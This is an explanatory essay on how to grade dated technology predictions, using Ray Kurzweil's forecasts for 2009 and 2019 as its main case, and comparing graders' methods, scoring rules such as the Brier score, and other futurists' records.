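# How Dated Technology Predictions from the 1990s and 2000s Turned Out, and What They Teach About AI Timelines

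## What it takes to grade an old prediction

In the 1990s and 2000s, futurists, engineers and expert panels published forecasts about computing, artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. Many of these forecasts named a year that has now passed, and a few people have checked how they turned out. Their findings bear on today's claims about when AI will reach some level of ability, which are also dated forecasts about machines that do not yet exist. But two people can score the same list of old predictions very differently, usually because they followed different rules.

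The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes that year in the present tense. He wrote that "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by small local networks. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked this prediction "essentially correct", his label for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. He pictured someone at a desk with a phone, a camera and a music player in their pockets and a notebook computer and a printer in front of them, and he counted each device as one or more computers.

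The verdict depends on the word "typically". If it means most people alive, the prediction failed, because Kurzweil himself cites an estimate that 67% of the world's inhabitants used mobile phones in 2009, which leaves about a third without even a phone. If it means an office worker in a rich country, the count comes close to a dozen, provided that a printer counts as "around" the body. If it means only that such a person would surprise nobody, the prediction passes. The word "computers" is also ambiguous. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie was willing to count anything with a microprocessor, but still asked how many people carried a dozen such devices and how many of the devices were networked. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade the same book. In a comment on his write-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*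 (2013), one reader complained that Kurzweil seemed to say "typical" where other people would say "common", and "common" for anything already on sale.

The wording of a date can also change the grade. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong gave a second group of volunteers an invented example in which a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" is false or weakly false, but the same forecast for "around 2018" is true or weakly true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this problem in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) by dating his forecasts in one of three ways: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after the end of 2049. Most older forecasters were less careful, so the grader has to supply a *grading rule*, the standard for calling a forecast right, partly right or wrong.

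### The measures

A forecast's *horizon* is the number of years from when it was made to the date it names, so a 1999 forecast about 2009 has a horizon of ten years. The *hit rate* of a set of forecasts is the share that a grader judges correct under a stated rule. For example, 30 correct forecasts out of 40 is a hit rate of 75%.

*Timing error* is the year an event happened minus the forecast year. In an earlier book, Kurzweil expected a computer to defeat the world chess champion by 1998. One did in 1997, so the timing error was −1 and the forecast was a hit. He also expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009, but IBM scheduled its 20-petaflop machine for 2012. On that schedule, the timing error is +3, and a strict grader would record a miss.

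Kurzweil has a reasonable complaint about strict graders. In 2002 he bet the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning it could pass for human in conversation. If a machine first passes in 2033, Kapor wins, but Kurzweil's forecast will have been only four years off over 27 years, which is still better than that of a sceptic who expected the wait to last centuries. Timing error captures this difference, unlike a hit rate. But if an event still hasn't happened, we know only the minimum timing error, which grows every year, so an average over the events that did happen leaves out the worst forecasts.

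A *baseline* is a simple prediction method against which to measure a forecaster's skill. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. One baseline is to assume no change, which gives 4.1 billion and is off by about 2 billion. Another is to compound the roughly 2% annual growth of the early 1970s, which gives about 6.7 billion and is off by about 0.6 billion. The forecast was off by about 0.25 billion, so it beat both baselines, but it beat the second by much less.

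The remaining measures need probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happened. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that someone who states the overall frequency of an event for every case has good calibration but no discrimination. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

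The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines both properties in one number. For $n$ forecasts, with $p_i$ the stated probability and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared miss:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is the best and 1 the worst, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. But a low score does not prove that a forecaster is well calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that it does among the common misconceptions.

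### Two forecasters with the same hit rate

Suppose Anna and Ben publish the same ten predictions, and five come true. Anna gave each prediction a 50% chance. Her squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ whether or not a prediction comes true, so her Brier score, the average of these errors, is 0.25. Ben gave each prediction a 90% chance. His squared error is $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ for each of the five hits and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ for each of the five misses, for a total of 4.10 and a Brier score of 0.41. Both have a hit rate of 50%, but Ben's score is worse because he was overconfident.

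A little algebra shows where Ben's extra 0.16 comes from. Put all forecasts that carry the same probability $p_g$ into one group $g$, let $s_g$ be that group's share of all the forecasts, and let $f_g$ be the fraction of the group that came true. The average cost within the group is

$$f_g(1-p_g)^2 + (1-f_g)p_g^2 = (p_g-f_g)^2 + f_g(1-f_g).$$

Summing over the groups, with $F$ for the overall fraction that came true, gives, in different symbols, the formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives:

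$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g s_g(p_g-f_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g s_g(f_g-F)^2 \;+\; F(1-F)$$

*Calibration in Context* (2026) calls the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it. The table adds Clara, who gave 90% to the five statements that came true and 10% to the five that did not.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Statements that came true | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
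|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Clara | 90% for five, 10% for five | 5 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A grader who has only the list of ten statements cannot tell these three people apart. Treating each flat statement as a forecast of 100% doesn't help. Every hit then scores 0 and every miss scores 1, so the Brier score is just one minus the hit rate.

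Ten predictions are also too few to show whether Anna or Ben is the better forecaster. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, luck alone gives the gap between their average Brier scores over $N$ questions a standard deviation below $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. Over 100 questions, with probabilities that differ by about 0.1, that limit is 0.01, and a gap has to exceed twice the limit, or 0.02, before it looks like skill. Anna's and Ben's probabilities differ by 0.4, so over ten questions the limit is about 0.13, and their gap of 0.16 is well below twice that. They would need more than 25 questions with the same pattern of results for the gap to pass this threshold.

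### Ways of arriving at a date

Forecasters use different methods to arrive at dates. *Trend extrapolation* extends the past trend of a measured quantity into the future; Kurzweil, for instance, starts from the exponential growth in computing power per dollar. A *narrative scenario* tells a connected story about a future year in which many developments happen together. Expert surveys collect dates from many specialists. In a *Delphi survey*, the organisers run several rounds and show the panel each round's answers before the next.

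*Insider judgment* comes from people who work on a technology and know its mechanisms and constraints. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu attributes forecasts made inside Microsoft to "deep domain knowledge" and to discussion among many people who had it. In a bet, two people who disagree put money on a dated statement and agree on the rules beforehand, as Kurzweil and Kapor did.

### Seven obstacles

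Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed), wanted to know how far to trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He searched for studies that had graded large collections of them and commissioned another. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises, for seven reasons:

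1. Forecasters often state their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge.
2. Even for a precise forecast, the facts needed to check it may be hard to find.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. Graders usually have no baseline, so they cannot tell how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.
6. Very few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts did better than others.
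7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasting that matters to the reader, which in Muehlhauser's case was forecasting about grants.

Anyone with the right statistics can grade his examples of precise forecasts. They include one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1987 that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990.

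Old predictions are hard to grade when their key terms are vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," and Muehlhauser asks what accuracy counts as reliable. Another from the same year was for "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or several ordinary vaccines in wide use. A third was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A fourth was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program would count if it could pass IQ tests but do nothing else, or if it could beat people at chess.

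The precise examples mostly forecast a quantity that some agency already measured. Forecasts about AI tend to be like the vague examples, which mostly say what a technology will be able to do or how many people will use it.

### What a later grader can repair

Missing facts are the easiest problem to deal with, because a grader can publish a guess and someone with better data can correct it. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The graders in the study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual number, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available figures covered other years. The graders had to do some guessing in both cases.

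A grader can only partly make up for a vague prediction. Sometimes every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, so the vagueness doesn't matter. Otherwise, the grader can publish a grading rule, or give the statement to several judges and report how much they disagree. This lets readers inspect the grading, but it can't recover what the forecaster meant. Muehlhauser describes a "human judge" approach that solves the problem, in which the forecaster names the judges at the outset and then forecasts their verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus used this approach for a question on whether there would be "fairly convincing evidence" for a disputed energy technology by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three named physicists would break a tie. The approach can't be used on a forecast from 1964, because the forecaster has to know who the judges are when making the forecast.

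Missing probabilities are a worse problem. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they said 50% and overconfident if they said 90%, as with Anna and Ben. Some researchers have proposed inferring a probability from the forecaster's wording, but people use "possibly" and "likely" for widely varying degrees of confidence, and Muehlhauser wanted to see much more testing before he relied on the method. Until that testing is done, graders can report hit rates and timing errors for most 1990s forecasts, but they can't assess calibration.

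The missing baseline matters because a forecaster can reach almost any hit rate by choosing easy targets. Armstrong told his second group of graders to ignore how trivial a prediction was, and under that rule "People will breathe oxygen" counts as true. Target choice also affects the scores of forecasts stated as probabilities. Hoessly notes that a forecaster who knows the exact chances will have an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on coin flips, despite being equally skilled at both.

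Combining different kinds of questions in one test can reverse the ranking of forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips, for an average score of 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, though predicting every rare event is arguably more impressive.

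Some of this can be fixed later. Where measurements go back far enough, a grader can extend the old trend using only data the forecaster could have seen, as with the population figures above. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes how ForecastBench, a current tournament for AI forecasters, adjusts scores for the estimated difficulty of each question. Estimating difficulty requires other forecasts of the same question from the same time, which seldom exist for an old book. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this need by giving the political experts he studied fixed answer options, so he knew how often a random guesser would be right, but an open-ended statement about 2009 has no such options. Polling people now would not help, because they know what happened. For Kurzweil's predictions, the nearest thing to a baseline from the time may be a copy of his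 book that belonged to one of Armstrong's commenters, who remembered reading it in high school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right.

Grading old predictions can't change the incentives forecasters had when they made them. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the forecasts, and forecasters who expect no check have little reason to be careful. It is also nearly impossible to tell afterward why some forecasters did better than others. If trend extrapolators have a higher hit rate than surveyed experts, their method may be better or they may have picked easier subjects, and only an experiment that assigned methods or questions at random could have separated the two explanations. How relevant the old predictions are depends on the reader's purpose, but a grader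 can describe the old questions fully enough for readers to judge how much they resemble their own.

### Counting claims

Someone has to decide what counts as one prediction before computing a hit rate. Rennie reports that Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil counted 147 later that year. Armstrong divided the text into 172 predictions.

How a grader divides a passage into predictions changes the score. Suppose a passage makes three unrelated claims, each with a 70% chance of coming true. A grader who marks them separately expects a hit rate of 70%, while one who counts them as a single prediction and requires all three expects $0.7^3$, or about 34%. Kurzweil did both. He split a sentence saying that telephone communication is mostly wireless and routinely includes moving images into two predictions and marked both correct, although he noted that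 most American carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. But he gave the dozen computers and the networks that link them a single grade. He also counted speech translation twice, as "correct" in his chapter on disabilities and as "essentially correct" in the one on communication.

Splitting a prediction into separate claims lets safe claims offset bold ones that fail. Kurzweil's book says of 2009 that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and then that local roads are still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, for a score of one out of two, but wondered why the second counted at all. Another commenter replied that the two claims are logically independent, so each deserves its own mark. That is correct, but under this rule a forecaster could add a safe claim to every bold one and never score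 below 50%. Rennie similarly complains that Kurzweil joins plainly correct statements to others that are somewhat off.

A subtler error is to count dependent claims separately when they come true but together when they fail. Suppose a prediction contains four claims, and the last three require the first. If all four come true, a grader will naturally count four hits. If the first fails, the other three fail too, but a lenient grader may count only one miss.

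Correlated claims make a forecaster's hit rate far less informative, even though they leave its expected value unchanged. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a forecaster can predict the continuation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of components on a chip) once, or can restate it as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software. At the extreme, someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for questions with outcomes as uncorrelated as possible, so that one lucky guess does not count as many correct predictions.

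Even weak correlations between predictions greatly reduce how much independent evidence they provide. If $n$ outcomes each have a correlation of $\rho$ with every other, their average varies as much as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent outcomes. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 predictions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. The links between Kurzweil's predictions are uneven, and some broke. As the same commenter noted, single processors stopped keeping pace with supercomputers in speed. Still, many of his forecasts for 2009 depend on computers becoming smaller, cheaper and faster, so his 147 predictions, or Armstrong's 172, provide much less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would.

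## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, scored by different graders

More people have probably graded Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* than any other forecasting book of its time. Their scores for its 2009 predictions range from 30% to 94% correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
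| Armstrong's direct volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second volunteer group, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil's "right" column includes the predictions he called "essentially correct". The volunteers' columns combine "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false". Their figures are percentages of votes, not of predictions.

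### Kurzweil's own scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when the book contained 108. IEEE Spectrum reported that he counted 102 of the 108 as correct, 89 of them entirely and 13 essentially. He rated 3 others as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as "just wrong", though he said that one had been tongue in cheek.

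By October, Kurzweil had graded a longer list of 147 predictions, marking 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, which is the figure his admirers repeat. Kurzweil was a generous grader both times, but his score fell by eight points in nine months.

Kurzweil's complaint about selective scoring is fair. He describes one critic who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored nearly all the rest. Scoring every prediction is the right way to avoid this, but the marks he gave are questionable.

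Kurzweil marked some predictions correct on the strength of a few examples. He counted the prediction that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used" as correct because some army units and a few consumers had them. For others he interpreted a word loosely. He had predicted computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included iPods worn as pins and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as correct, while citing a forecast that chips with the newest kind of vertical wiring would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, called 3D chips a niche product.

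Kurzweil excused predictions that came true late by saying that he had specified decades, not years, but the chapter containing them begins "It is now 2009." He also rated his prediction that people would create most text by dictation "partially correct," although he conceded in the same entry that most text was not dictated.

Rennie's best argument is about Kurzweil's claim in a 2005 talk that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the claim was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of a computer's work, that had already happened by then, and much of the audience may have had such a device in their pockets.

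Some of the predictions from 1999 fail the same test. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras, music players, phones and game players as portable computers. By that definition the statement was already true in 1999, when mobile phones and Game Boys far outnumbered laptops. Kurzweil objects to graders who apply today's marketing categories to his old words, but a grader also has to apply the same definition to the year a prediction was made and the year it was for. If a loose reading makes a prediction true on the day it was written, the forecaster deserves no credit for predicting a change.

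### The volunteers' scores for 2009

Before recruiting other graders, Armstrong drew ten of the predictions at random and graded them himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader then graded the same ten before looking at anyone else's answers and accepted only two, a hit rate of 20% compared with Armstrong's 50%. The reader thought they differed mainly because Armstrong gave a "weakly true" when most of a prediction held up, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right. This comparison is about as clean as any in the record, because both people graded the same statements within a few years of the target date.

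One of the reader's two passes was nearly a fail. The reader had not known that the technology existed, and changed the mark after following Armstrong's link. Kurzweil could reasonably say that other volunteers made similar mistakes without anyone correcting them. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's defence of each item to see how many grades change, but nobody seems to have tried it.

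For the full study, nine direct volunteers rated the predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They cast 42% of their votes for true or weakly true and 46% for false or weakly false. The second group, recruited through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, cast 30% for true or weakly true and 57% for false or weakly false. In both groups, a little over 10% of the votes were "cannot decide".

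Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported, since neither group's score came within 40 points of Kurzweil's own 86%. The evidence that he was an acceptable forecaster is much weaker. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was well above chance, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, he called his view a "subjective impression" and said there was no decent way to establish a base rate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies, alongside the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field.

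### The volunteers' scores for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 into 105 statements. He sent them to 46 volunteers, and 34 returned grades, for a total of 3,078 assessments. He told them to judge the world as it stood in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. The technology news site Slashdot gave the full breakdown: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% "cannot decide", 15% weakly false and 52% false. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

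Kurzweil's predictions did much worse over twenty years than over ten. Armstrong had asked his readers to guess the result before seeing it, since a longer horizon might give trends more time to outweigh noise. One reader adjusted the 2009 results towards "false" and predicted that 35–45% of the votes would be flatly false, but the actual share was even higher.

Another reader had worried that some volunteers would forget that 1 meant true and 5 meant false, and grade everything backwards. The results make this unlikely. On five statements, every assessor who gave a grade chose 5, so nobody who graded those five can have reversed the scale.

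### Votes or predictions

Slashdot reported that the assessors rated 12% of Kurzweil's *predictions* as true. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, interpreted the figure the same way when he judged Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Dan Luu objected that 12% is the share of all *votes* that were "true". Because assessors could skip questions, he considered the figure nonsensical and unsuitable for almost any use.

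Luu is right about what the figure counts, but it is not nonsense. Suppose that $A$ assessors each grade all $N$ predictions, and let $t_{ai}$ be 1 if assessor $a$ calls prediction $i$ true and 0 otherwise. Then the share of votes for "true" is

$$\frac{1}{AN}\sum_{a}\sum_{i} t_{ai} \;=\; \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t_{ai}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the hit rate that one assessor gives Kurzweil, so the vote share is the average of the assessors' hit rates. It is a sensible measure of the score a typical assessor would give if only a flat "true" counted.

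The equation is exact only if nobody skips a statement. In the 2020 study, 24 of the 34 assessors graded all 105 statements, for 2,520 assessments, or 82% of the total. The other ten graded about 56 each. Each volunteer's file was in random order, so someone who worked from the top and then gave up had graded a random sample. Only four people left gaps between the statements they graded, and when Armstrong excluded them, the 2019 results were the same to two significant figures.

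Letting graders choose which predictions to grade may have affected the 2009 results. Luu counted 506 grades for the 172 predictions, about three each. According to Luu, Armstrong graded everything, one other person graded 68%, and nobody else reached half. This doesn't quite match *Assessing Kurzweil*, where Armstrong thanks a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, for grading every prediction. Armstrong also averaged the results person by person so that the busiest graders would not dominate, and this changed very little. But this averaging can't correct for people who graded only a few predictions and chose the easier ones.

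Even if no votes are missing, the share of "true" votes can differ greatly from the share of predictions judged true. Suppose five people grade five predictions, using only "true" (1) and "false" (5), and a fifth of all the votes are "true".

| How the "true" votes fall | Votes for "true" | Most graders say true | Mean rounds to "true" | Most graders say false | Mean rounds to "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
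| All five on one prediction | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| One on each prediction | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, every prediction has a mean of 4.2, which rounds to "weakly false". Under a majority rule, the same votes make all five predictions "false".

Luu rounded the means. On the real data, only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as "true", with means of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45; the next best had 1.6. This is how he argued that an accuracy of perhaps 3% had become 12%. Rounding also cuts the "false" share from 52% to 30%, because only 32 predictions had a mean of 4.5 or more. The remaining 70 fall in between.

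Rounding the mean is also a very strict test of "true". If 29 of 34 assessors call a prediction flatly true and five call it flatly false, the mean is about 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the prediction doesn't count as true. Luu acknowledges that one could use the median or the most common answer instead. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the mean, the spread and the share of "cannot decide" votes for each statement, but finding the most common answer requires the individual votes, which Armstrong put in a separate spreadsheet.

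The effect of the choice of rule depends on how much the assessors disagreed. The standard deviation of their grades averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the votes were spread evenly over the five grades, and 2 if half the assessors said "true" and half said "false". So the actual votes fall between the two rows of the table. The average assessor called 12% of the predictions flatly true, and the panel came close to agreeing on 3%.

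### Luu's count

Luu did his own grading as well. He took the list of dated predictions from Kurzweil's Wikipedia page, in the version that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure. He judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 with some arguable cases added. He left out predictions that he considered undefined, and a few that he did not think worth looking up. On several items he and Kurzweil mostly agree about the facts:

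| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct: wireless links are spreading | No: cables were nowhere near disappearing even in 2022 |
| Computers come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and books | Essentially correct | No: only the book-sized ones existed |
| People use displays built into eyeglasses | Correct: some people do | No: pilots already had such displays in 1999 |
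| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | Correct, with a good graphics card | Undefined: technically true, but peak speed is a poor measure |

Luu also worked from paraphrases, some of which are harder to satisfy than the original predictions. Kurzweil's book says of 2009 that "The majority of reading is done on displays", which is plausible if e-mail and web pages count as reading. In the Wikipedia list, this became a claim that most *books* would be read on screens, which was plainly false in 2009. Kurzweil should be scored on his own words, so Luu's 7% is better treated as a lower bound.

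Luu's strict reading of "and" also gives Kurzweil no credit for foreseeing the wide use of neural nets, one of the most impressive predictions in the book. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use in 2019, and Luu marked the prediction wrong because it required both. Genetic algorithms never became central to computing, but neural nets did, which few people in 1999 would have expected.

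### Which subjects went well

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. The assessors unanimously called five statements false, and all five concern simulated presence or touch. Kurzweil wrote that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, that these could fool someone about whether another person was in the room, and that a "fully convincing" tactile environment would be widely available. He also wrote that people would use this environment for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it even with a human partner nearby. At least three of the statements depend on convincing artificial touch, which never arrived, so these are hardly five separate failures.

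The two highest-rated statements were about society. The best, with a mean of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue and databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong defends both, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But the first statement and part of the second predicted that something would stay the same. The predictions Luu counted as correct were similar. They included continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants, which surgeons were already fitting in 1999.

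A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, and did much better on software. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube lattices to be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, but chips are still silicon. He also expected electronic memory to have fully replaced spinning disks, which data centres still buy in bulk. Raw computing power is an exception, since the amount he predicted $1,000 would buy arrived roughly on time. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his forecast of a life expectancy above 100 with an actual US figure of 78.9 years.

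On software, the same commenter pointed to speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which had become good only in the few years before 2020. The commenter thought nobody extrapolating from the speech and translation systems of 1999 would have expected them. This is the most encouraging part of the record for a reader interested in AI, but it is one person's impression, not a tally. Another reader looked for a few underlying patterns that would explain most of the variation in the 2020 votes, but the strongest accounted for only 14% of it, so a simple split by subject probably doesn't explain much.

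### Late or wrong?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he was right but early. The claim that his 2009 predictions had mostly come true by 2019 goes back at least to a thread on a futurist forum. In one version of this defense, everything arrives ten years late, so the predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. In the other, things happen at half the speed he expected, so his twenty-year forecasts take forty years and the predictions for 2019 should come true by 2039. One of Armstrong's readers gave the first version a 15% chance and the second 25%. The 2009 predictions can't help decide between the two, because under both versions they should come true by 2019.

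No one seems to have fully rescored the 2009 predictions since. The closest thing is a set of remarks Luu made in 2022 while grading predictions for 2010 or earlier. Robotic legs for paraplegics were still not in meaningful use, and computers did not dominate the classroom, though a generous grader could say they did. Intelligent answering machines that screen calls arguably existed, and translating telephones worked well enough to help a tourist get around. By Luu's remarks, most of what Kurzweil predicted for 2009 had still not happened by 2022.

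Some of the misses have since come true, or nearly so:

- Kurzweil expected people to use translating telephones commonly in 2009. Samsung built live translation of calls into its main phones in January 2024, and Apple followed in September 2025. That is a timing error of at least +15 years, and it may be larger, because having a feature on a phone is not the same as commonly using it.
- He wrote that unmanned intelligent aircraft would dominate warfare in 2009. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, although human pilots still steered the majority of them. The timing error is about +16 years.
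- He expected computers that make their own art and music to emerge in all fields of the arts by 2019. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, and song generators such as Suno in 2023, so the timing error is about +3 or +4 years.

These dates don't fit either version of "right but early." Translation and drones took longer than they would have with a ten-year delay or progress at half speed, and computer art arrived well before 2029.

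Driverless cars are harder to classify. Kurzweil expected them mostly on his intelligent highways. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, but only on ordinary streets, and did not offer the public freeway trips until November 2025. The cars rely on their own sensors and maps, not on equipment in the road. So part of the prediction came true, but late, with different technology, and on ordinary streets before highways. His bolder claim for 2019, that the law would ban people from driving on highways without computer assistance, has still not come true.

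Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote in 2019. Both predictions were false that year. They became widely true in 2020 because of the pandemic, and then most schools and many offices returned to meeting in person. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the technology had been good enough for about a decade, but people hadn't wanted it. Getting these predictions right required forecasting what people would want as well as what the technology could do.

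Other failed predictions show little sign of coming true late. Paper books are not close to obsolete, household robots are neither ubiquitous nor reliable, and nobody has a fully convincing tactile environment at home. Each now has a timing error of at least +7 years.

Armstrong noticed that many of the predictions, once true, stay true. If technology keeps advancing, their hit rate should therefore rise each time someone rescores them, and it would rise even for a forecaster who had picked the dates at random. A better score in 2029 would show that Kurzweil named things people could eventually build, but not that he knew when they would build them.

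## Other futurists compared with technology insiders

Kurzweil's low scores may come from his own habits, or futurists in general may be bad at dates. Luu's 2022 comparison of forecasters, which included Kurzweil, helps to separate these explanations. Luu had been reading claims about the next 10 to 50 years, but few of the people who make such claims have a track record yet, so he graded older forecasters and asked which of their methods had worked.

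Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people whose results he already knew. He reviewed eight of them and set aside six others, mostly because he found little he could grade. Only three of the eight had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate the percentage that were correct. Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt wrote too vaguely to score. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill made only a few predictions that Luu could check, and he found none correct.

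Luu graded the others as strictly as he graded Kurzweil, taking each statement as written. He didn't count statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. Excluding these hedged statements should leave the claims the futurists felt surest of, which makes their low scores look worse.

Kaku had promised to do better than other futurists. His 1997 book *Visions* drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists over ten years, and he presented the result as an emerging consensus among them. He called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous". Luu read from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, so the 3% score covers only that part. The score seems to come from half credit for a single prediction, because Luu says full credit for it would double the score to 6%. That implies Luu graded about 17 predictions.

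With so few predictions, each verdict matters. Kaku predicted that scientists would decode the complete human genome by 2005. The Human Genome Project announced that it had finished in 2003, although other researchers did not fill the last gaps until 2022. Luu's total implies that he gave this prediction at most half a mark. He also rejected "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back", a prediction for 2020, because Kaku implied that everyone would do it. Smart speakers were in tens of millions of homes by then, and a lenient grader would have passed it. Other predictions fail under any grading rule. Kaku expected a microprocessor to cost one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020. Luu combined many further predictions that depended on these nearly free chips into one entry, which spared Kaku many more misses.

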